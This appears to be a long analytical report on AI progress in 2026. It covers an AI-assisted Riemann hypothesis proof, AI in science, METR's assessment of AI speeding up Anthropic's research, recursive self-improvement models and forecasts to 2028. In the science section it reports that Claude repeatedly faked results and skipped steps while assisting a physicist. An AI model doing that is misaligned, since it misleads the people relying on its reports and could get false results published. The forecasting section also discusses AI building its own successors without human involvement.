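Others could check the proof for themselves because Alpöge released it as more than 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities spent the next day doing so. On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

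Their checks covered each gap the kernel leaves. People had written the statement in Mathlib well before the proof existed, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't have replaced it with an easier one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that earlier work. Sutherland compiled every file and found that the proof used only the three standard axioms, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Several independent checkers accepted the proof, one in just over three minutes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

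Mathematicians broadly accept that the proof is correct, but nobody fully understands it yet. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right book in a library of every possible book, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

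The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

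Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may have been close to a proof without AI. On the same day, he released an incomplete draft that he had worked on for almost 12 years. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that the draft takes a completely different approach and that Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers it credible. If it holds up, mathematicians could have solved the problem on their own, and Claude's most measurable contribution was to help Alpöge finish in six weeks.

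### How independent was the work?

The table applies the tests for an independent researcher to the main results, all of which were new.

| Work | Did AI choose the approach? | Length of work | Formal check | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's two solutions in Epoch's fixed-budget run | Yes | 15 and 16 hours | Complete | None during the attempt |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Disputed | 88 hours, with about 10,000 agents | Complete | Largely undisclosed |
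| Most of OpenAI's October manuscripts | Apparently | Computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Many of the proofs | One prompt, by OpenAI's account |
| Riemann hypothesis | Partly | About six weeks, alongside Alpöge | Complete | Alpöge steered the work |

No result clearly passes every test. Epoch's run is the best evidence that AI can work alone, because Epoch published the method and nobody helped the model while it worked. However, each solution took less than a day. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for almost four days and would pass if they found the approach themselves. The Riemann proof is the most impressive result but the least independent. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

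Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking and explain their answers well enough for others to build on them. Soon after the Riemann proof was announced, Tao said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing" from it and compared the method to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. A readable version of the proof could change his mind. Alpöge has promised to write one, though he admits that the code is "full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

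Timothy Gowers, who like Tao has won the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, thinks AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to near that of a top researcher within the year (Mediafax, *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*). That seems a fair description of its ability to solve problems. Tao himself had guessed in October that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not come before 2050, so the speed surprised even someone who follows the field closely. In late 2026, AI can solve some important open problems alone once a person has stated them, but little public evidence shows that it can run a research programme in mathematics, where each result suggests the next question.

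### The evidence from science

Outside mathematics, the most prominent claim of 2026 concerned enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. In September, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). But a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

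If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude may still have contributed something, but the case is poor evidence of independent discovery. Even Anthropic claimed only that Claude had helped. As in the Navier–Stokes dispute, scientists had put unpublished work into an AI company's product before the company announced a related result. Lean could confirm the Navier–Stokes proof regardless of where the ideas came from, but other laboratories have to confirm by experiment what an enzyme does.

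Scientists at Harvard report that AI saves them a lot of time but does not work very independently. *The 'atomic bomb' of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026) describes how the theoretical physicist Matthew Schwartz guided Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 as he would a second-year graduate student. He finished a paper in two weeks and thinks it would otherwise have taken him three to five months. But Claude repeatedly faked results and skipped steps. Schwartz spent more than 50 hours supervising it, exchanged more than 51,000 messages and reviewed 110 drafts. He also checked the work against his own calculations, which he kept from the model.

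Fifty hours over two weeks is more than half of full-time work, so Claude was a fast assistant that needed a lot of attention. Schwartz also had to be able to do the physics himself, because a less expert user might have published the faked results.

His colleague Michael Brenner found a way to rely less on expert supervision. His team had AI write many different programs for tasks such as forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions or mapping brain activity in zebrafish, then searched for the ones that performed best. A computer can score a forecast against what really happened, which is a little like checking a proof in Lean. But unlike a valid proof, which stays valid, a program that scores well may stop working when conditions change.

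These accounts come from enthusiastic users, and nobody compared their projects with similar ones done without AI. They are also dated, since Schwartz used a model from 2025 and the Harvard scientists spoke in April, before any of the year's famous proofs. Repeating Schwartz's experiment with GPT-6 Astra or a newer Claude would show whether a physicist still has to spend 50 hours catching mistakes.

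### Why mathematics moved first

Automatic checking is probably the main reason. Astra's 172 failed attempts at the harder Erdős problems cost Epoch money but took almost no expert time, because a program checked the proofs. If each attempt had needed a three-month laboratory experiment, a single team would have spent 43 years on them. Automatic checking also helps in training, because a program can score millions of attempts.

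Mathematics also needs no laboratory. An AI can read the literature, try an idea and write up the result entirely on a computer, and the best-known problems have precise criteria for what would count as a solution. In biology, much of the work is growing cells, repairing equipment and finding out whether a surprising measurement is a discovery or the result of a contaminated sample.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that the hardest intellectual problems in almost every field outside mathematics are easier than the Riemann hypothesis. In a post summarised in Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), he says that in those fields AI lacks only specialist know-how, connections to the necessary tools and data, and experiments. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, however, raises the possibility that the intelligence needed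 for such a proof doesn't carry over far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Astra's results in 2026 give some reason to doubt Wang's view of intelligence as a single quantity that a system either has enough of or doesn't. Astra solved nearly every Tier 4 problem but only a few of Bloom's 68, though both tests are mathematics. Know-how may also be a larger obstacle than Wang suggests. An experienced biologist knows which results to distrust, and much of that knowledge has never appeared in a paper that a model could learn from.

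Even if Wang is right about intelligence, experiments limit how much time AI can save. Suppose a biology project takes two months of thinking and analysis and ten months of experiments. An AI that did all the thinking and analysis instantly would shorten the project by only a sixth. To save more time, it would have to choose better experiments so that the team needed fewer. AI may become very good at this, but testing each choice takes weeks or months, and the model gets far less practice than in mathematics.

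The pattern should carry over best to fields where a computer can do most of the checking. Theoretical computer science is almost the same as mathematics in this respect, and OpenAI's October release includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of that field's main open problems. Software comes next, although a program can pass every test and still be badly designed. AI research is between mathematics and biology, because its experiments run on computers and usually end in a score, but the largest ones are expensive and take months.

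## Can AI research on AI cause the next jump?

If AI becomes good at AI research, every later advance in AI could come sooner. By October 2026, AI was probably speeding up progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, to about 1.6 times what it would otherwise have been. That is enough to bring new abilities forward by months. It is much less certain whether these gains will compound enough to cause a jump, which depends largely on how far better software can make up for a shortage of computing power.

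### How much of the work AI already does

OpenAI says it had built its research intern, the step below an independent researcher, by September 2026, but its agents still need a lot of help. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share they complete unaided reportedly rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

The estimated speed of this progress depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The compounding formula implies that the length of task the agents complete half the time doubled in about 7.6 months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. With the gentler slope that Zhao used as an illustration, the same figures imply a doubling in about 3.6 months, in line with METR's newer estimates.

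The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's progress on real work is falling behind the forecasts. He cites data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than in benchmarks. From June to October, the length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than predicted by METR's trend or by *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark design. A computer has to be able to mark each task as a success or a failure, so designers choose tidy tasks.

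Naam's explanation is convincing, but his growth figures are less so. They cover only four months, and people tend to give an agent harder work as it improves, which can hold its success rate down. He also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. This share rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they could be too generous. Even if the ratings are right, the work Claude leads can't by itself account for a doubling of the pace. If that 26 percent took no human time, staff would have about 1.35 times as much time for everything else. Most of any larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the work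 they still lead.

AI is weakest at deciding what a research result means. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have been hard on any answer that differed from their own, but they were better qualified than anyone else to judge whether the agents had learned something true.

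More capable models have come out since, and existing tests are becoming less able to measure them. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly improving at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

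### More code, but how much more research?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies (Kwa, 2026). He assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, then applies several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

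A simple case shows why the assumption about quality matters. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and every project needs a fixed amount of it. If coding became instant, she could do twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. Eight times as much code would therefore mean about four times as much per project. The extra code could be valuable, for instance if she tests ten versions of an idea instead of picking one by intuition. But one reply to Kwa suggests that a team may test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

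Employees' estimates are higher still. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model in October said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

A claimed productivity gain needs a precise definition before anyone can test it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an earlier claimed fourfold gain as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who each did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The article describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

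METR also gives these estimates little weight. In discussing its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) acknowledges that people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for drawing conclusions from a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, which METR considers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

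Even if every answer were accurate, the company as a whole would not be 12 times as fast. An engineer who writes a program in ten minutes instead of two hours still has to wait for a free cluster of chips to run it on.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR staff look beyond these proxies by giving them access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and the company's analyses of how much AI was helping. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

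In return, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

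The most important public figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models have gained points on it about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which also considered redacted evidence, judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

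METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae notes that this estimate is very uncertain.

The new pace is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum user's reworking of METR's chart. If the old pace was 15 points, Anthropic is gaining 14 more points a year than before, and 80 percent of that is 11.2. Without AI's help, it would be gaining about 17.8 points a year, so AI is multiplying the pace by 29/17.8, or about 1.6. More generally, if progress is g times as fast as before and a share s of the excess comes from AI, then

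$$\text{AI's multiplier} = \frac{g}{g - s(g-1)}$$

The table gives the result for METR's central figure and for the two values it would not find surprising.

| Overall speed-up | AI caused half of the excess | AI caused 80 percent | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

Anthropic's own statements mostly fall inside this range. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold speed-up caused by AI. According to Thezvi, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR estimated 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. The September finding is consistent with METR's estimate because total progress can nearly double while AI's contribution stays well below a factor of two.

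Anthropic was less open in August. Its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

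Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. An overall pace of 1.9 and an AI multiplier of 1.6 can support either view, depending on how strictly one reads the automation condition.

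Few people expected such a large effect so soon. Thezvi reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Was AI really the cause?

The best objection to METR's explanation is that Anthropic may have got its speed-up from reasoning models, only later than OpenAI did. nostalgebraist makes this case in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short forum comments. OpenAI's pace of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough then.

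METR partly agrees. It thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Its explanation requires the earlier causes to have faded while AI took over and kept up the pace. But OpenAI's faster trend has lasted two years without fading. If reasoning could sustain OpenAI's trend for that long, it could presumably sustain Anthropic's for one year. METR may have a good answer, but its reasons for crediting AI are in the redacted evidence.

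OpenAI offers a partial test because its researchers also have powerful agents. If agents double the pace of progress, OpenAI should speed up a second time. There is no public sign of this yet, as GPT-6 Astra was only about six weeks ahead of Epoch's trend in September. However, Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when its unreleased models are included, and OpenAI has published no comparable scores for its newest models.

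METR's estimate depends heavily on those unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. With public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could say that progress jumped at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, and otherwise kept the same pace. Dprkay found that a Mythos jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits METR's chart quite well. Progress still speeds up on this reading, but by less than METR's factor of 1.9.

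The index also has weaknesses. It measures tasks that are easy to check, on which AI has improved fastest, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, then 29 points would be a speed-up of only 1.6 times, and causes other than AI may account for some of that. AI probably does speed up Anthropic's research noticeably, since the interviews, internal data and benchmark trend all point to a speed-up. The evidence that AI has nearly doubled the pace is much weaker.

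### When does faster research feed on itself?

A one-time speed-up in research would make every later advance arrive sooner, but progress would then continue at a steady new pace. Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

Economists have a simple formula for this, and it is a natural starting point for the subject of Cunningham and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). (Recursive self-improvement means that AI designs its own successors without human help.) Let A be the level of AI software and R the amount of research effort. In suitable units, the proportional growth rate of A is

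$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because teams working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

When people do all the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, R rises with A. In the simplest case, the two rise in proportion, and the growth rate becomes

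$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is greater than β, every improvement makes the next one come faster. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI does all the work. The table uses invented values, with the first doubling of A set at six months.

| λ | β | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2 | 18 months |
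| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2 | 34 months |

If the top row continued, A would become infinite after 32 months. That can't happen, so something the formula leaves out, most likely computing power, would have to slow the process first.

### The limit set by computing power

Researchers need chips to find out whether their ideas work. Suppose research effort depends on labour L and on computing power for experiments C, with equal weight:

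$$R = L^{1/2}C^{1/2}$$

AI can multiply L, but that doesn't add chips. If L rises in proportion to A while C stays fixed, the condition for accelerating growth changes from λ > β to λ/2 > β. With the values in the top row of the table, λ/2 is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so the feedback loop now slows down. The first four doublings take 6, 6.4, 6.9 and 7.4 months.

In this example, growth would stay steady if computing power doubled every two years, the time A takes to rise 16-fold. Companies can probably manage that as long as money keeps coming in. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But progress would then depend on how fast other companies can make chips and build power stations, which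 AI research can't quickly speed up.

Cotra uses the same equal weighting to estimate how much AI must already be helping Anthropic's researchers. Capability grows through both larger training runs and better methods. If each used to contribute half of progress and only methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of two to three.

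Labour is half of research effort in this model, so multiplying it by four only doubles R. Cotra treats progress as proportional to R (λ = 1), so AI would have to multiply the researchers' labour by four to nine to make methods improve two to three times as fast. She then raises her estimate to perhaps ten, because faster research has already used up some of the easier ideas.

She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that employees reported. The agreement provides less support than it seems to, because METR considers the employees' answers very weak evidence and her own estimate could be far too high or too low. Her calculation also assumes that AI caused most of the speed-up. If the speed-up came mainly from reasoning models, it would not show that AI multiplies anyone's labour by ten.

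The effect of one tenfold gain in labour is also weak evidence of what the next would do. The table compares Cotra's model with one in which a quarter of research time is spent waiting for experiments that more labour cannot shorten.

| Labour multiplied by | Pace of research if labour and computing power have equal weight | Pace if a quarter of the time is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 times | 2.3 times |
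| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.1 times |
| 30 | 5.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 3.9 times |

The two models predict almost the same speed-up at a tenfold gain. At a hundredfold gain, one predicts research ten times as fast as before, while the other, which limits the speed-up to a factor of four, predicts hardly more than the current one. METR's 2026 data could fit either model.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, draws a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He breaks the loop into three links: better AI adds research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better AI. METR's report made him much more confident in the first link, because a moderate gain on the index seems to have brought a large gain in labour.

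Davidson changed his mind only slightly about whether labour can replace computing power. A doubling of the pace rules out some economists' view that scarce computing power would hold progress back almost from the start. But he had always thought a later limit more plausible, and the report's findings don't rule that out. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so researchers could not discover them through small experiments.

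Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that an explosive acceleration would follow. This seems like the right reading of the evidence, because AI can take over research tasks one after another even if each new model speeds up research a little less than the last.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in methods, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found good evidence that progress can continue or simply found no evidence of a limit.

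### A faster pace or a single leap?

Anthropic's recent record may show both an acceleration and a trend break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) examines Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. By AI Impacts' method, more than eight months of progress in two months is a jump of more than six months. The article converts the gain on the index into a time horizon of 87 hours, up from about 12. METR's tests can't confirm this because they are unreliable above 16 hours.

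If the estimate is right, Mythos Preview was a real break from the trend, though smaller than the year's worth of progress that would make a single release stand out. Nothing suggests that AI systems doing research caused it. Mythos was a new, larger family of models, so people's decision to train a larger model may explain much of the gain. Mythos may still have contributed to the acceleration that followed, because Anthropic's staff could then use it in their work.

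A steadily faster pace makes sudden changes more likely in two other ways. First, if progress rose from 15 to 29 points a year, companies that release a model every two months would bring the public about 5 points at a time instead of 2.5. Second, a company could build up a 15-point jump by holding back its models for about six months instead of a year, or for three months if the pace doubled again. A three-month delay could easily happen for ordinary reasons, such as a safety test that goes badly.

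AI would also reach capability thresholds sooner. Suppose an AI needs another 29 points before it can complete a month-long project without help. That would take almost two years at the old pace and one year at the new one.

To cause a leap by itself, AI research on AI would have to find one improvement, or a cluster of them, worth a year or more of ordinary progress. This is what Pachocki means by an avalanche in deep learning. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's intern is evidence of such an avalanche, since both involve AI that mainly helps people do ordinary research faster. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The reasoning method shows that one idea can be worth a great deal, but OpenAI took about three years to turn it into a product.

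AI could shorten those three years considerably, but a new idea about pretraining would still need months of training and testing. If an agent at OpenAI had an idea in January 2028 that was worth a year of progress, the company's researchers might know by spring that it worked, and everyone else might find out in the autumn.

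## What do forecasters expect by the end of 2028?

The forecasters who expect the fastest progress think AI will probably take over AI research in 2027, while the median expert on a large panel expects artificial general intelligence in 2050. These are different events, so the forecasters disagree less than the dates suggest. Very few published forecasts address a sudden jump.

### What each forecast predicts

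The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts several milestones, including the automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

A superhuman AI researcher would have to do much more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A later milestone is an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

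In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives at least a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance at about 30 percent by the end of 2027. Together, these figures imply about a 43 percent chance of it happening in 2028 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027.

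OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is less demanding, because people would still set the system's goals and the company could meet the target without laying anyone off. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was "making strong progress" toward a model that can advance deep learning and alignment by that date, according to The Indian Express.

The slower forecasts mostly concern broader abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the first general AI system. The second also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, a skill an AI researcher would never need.

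| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 | Not stated separately |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its successor alone | About 30 percent by the end of 2027, at least 60 percent by the end of 2028 | None |
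| OpenAI, 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, with no probability |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Median of August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median of October 2032 | None |
| Expert panel, April to May 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

Some of these conditions change the forecast considerably. The median panelist gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, so the panel's overall estimate for AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent.

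The AI Futures Project's condition that nobody slows down may not hold either. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, and several leading companies have backed a call to slow down, although President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive opposed it. For example, if a superhuman AI researcher has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a one-in-four chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past 2027, the overall chance is 45 percent.

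### What moved the AI Futures Project

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than anyone else in the group, gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His colleague Eli Lifland's median forecast was about 2030. By 10 November, everyone who wrote the update thought such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Its central figures were that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI had caused about 80 percent of the increase. From these, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

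They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
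| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing and what the results mean. The straight-line method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without speeding up again, so its forecast of 2027 doesn't depend on AI improving itself ever faster.

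The methods roughly agree, but they aren't independent. All of them use evidence from Anthropic, so if Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from adopting reasoning models late, most of the dates would be too early. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If AI caused 80 percent of the excess in each case, its contribution would be between about 1.1 and 2.1 times. The article adds that the forecasters see much less public evidence for the 80 percent figure than for the overall speed-up.

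The February 2027 date deserves the least weight because it comes from the few model runs that produced a result that was very unlikely under the model. If METR's estimate is somewhat too high, progress in those runs is too fast. Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, and they could not determine why their model had been wrong.

Other readers of METR's report changed their minds less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Assuming no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano now expects progress to become very rapid very soon. This is compatible with Christiano's 2018 argument that progress would probably be gradual, since gradual progress can be fast.

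### Clark's argument for 2028

Clark's forecast came six months before METR's report and draws on public evidence. He argues that AI advances mostly through routine engineering, in which researchers take a working system, make it larger, find what breaks and fix it. An AI that could do all of this might improve its successors without a brilliant idea.

He then reviews tests of the separate skills. On CORE-Bench, which asks an AI to reproduce the results of published research from the original code, the best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up training a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the training 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

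AI agents did worse than human experts at training models after pretraining. In a test on several small models, the best agents scored 25 to 28 percent, while the experts who produced the standard versions of those models scored 51 percent.

Clark was unsure whether AI could have original ideas. He cited a team that tried a Google model on about 700 Erdős problems and got 13 solutions, only one of which the team found interesting. The mathematics results later in 2026 weaken that doubt. But most of his other evidence comes from tasks that a computer can score, whereas the agents Kirgis and colleagues studied did all the engineering and still reached conclusions that experts rejected. Clark expects AI to build a successor to a smaller, cheaper model first. This seems sound, though that first step might be much less dramatic than his headline forecast suggests.

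### Reasons to expect slower progress

The expert panel's date is late partly because its definition requires AI to beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation. The date therefore depends on the last occupation in which AI does so, and AI could do excellent AI research years earlier. The panelists also disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

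Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 (Grace and colleagues). A later AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an important unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

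Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power. He argues that companies achieved much of their recent progress by multiplying the computing power they use to train models with reinforcement learning and to run them for longer on each problem. Each further multiplication costs far more than the last. If Ord is right, forecasts that assume progress will continue at its 2026 rate would be too high.

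Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported in September 2026. He thinks a system has to learn how the physical world behaves and can't learn this from text alone. That objection applies more strongly to a household robot than to an AI that does research, which works mostly with code, text and test scores.

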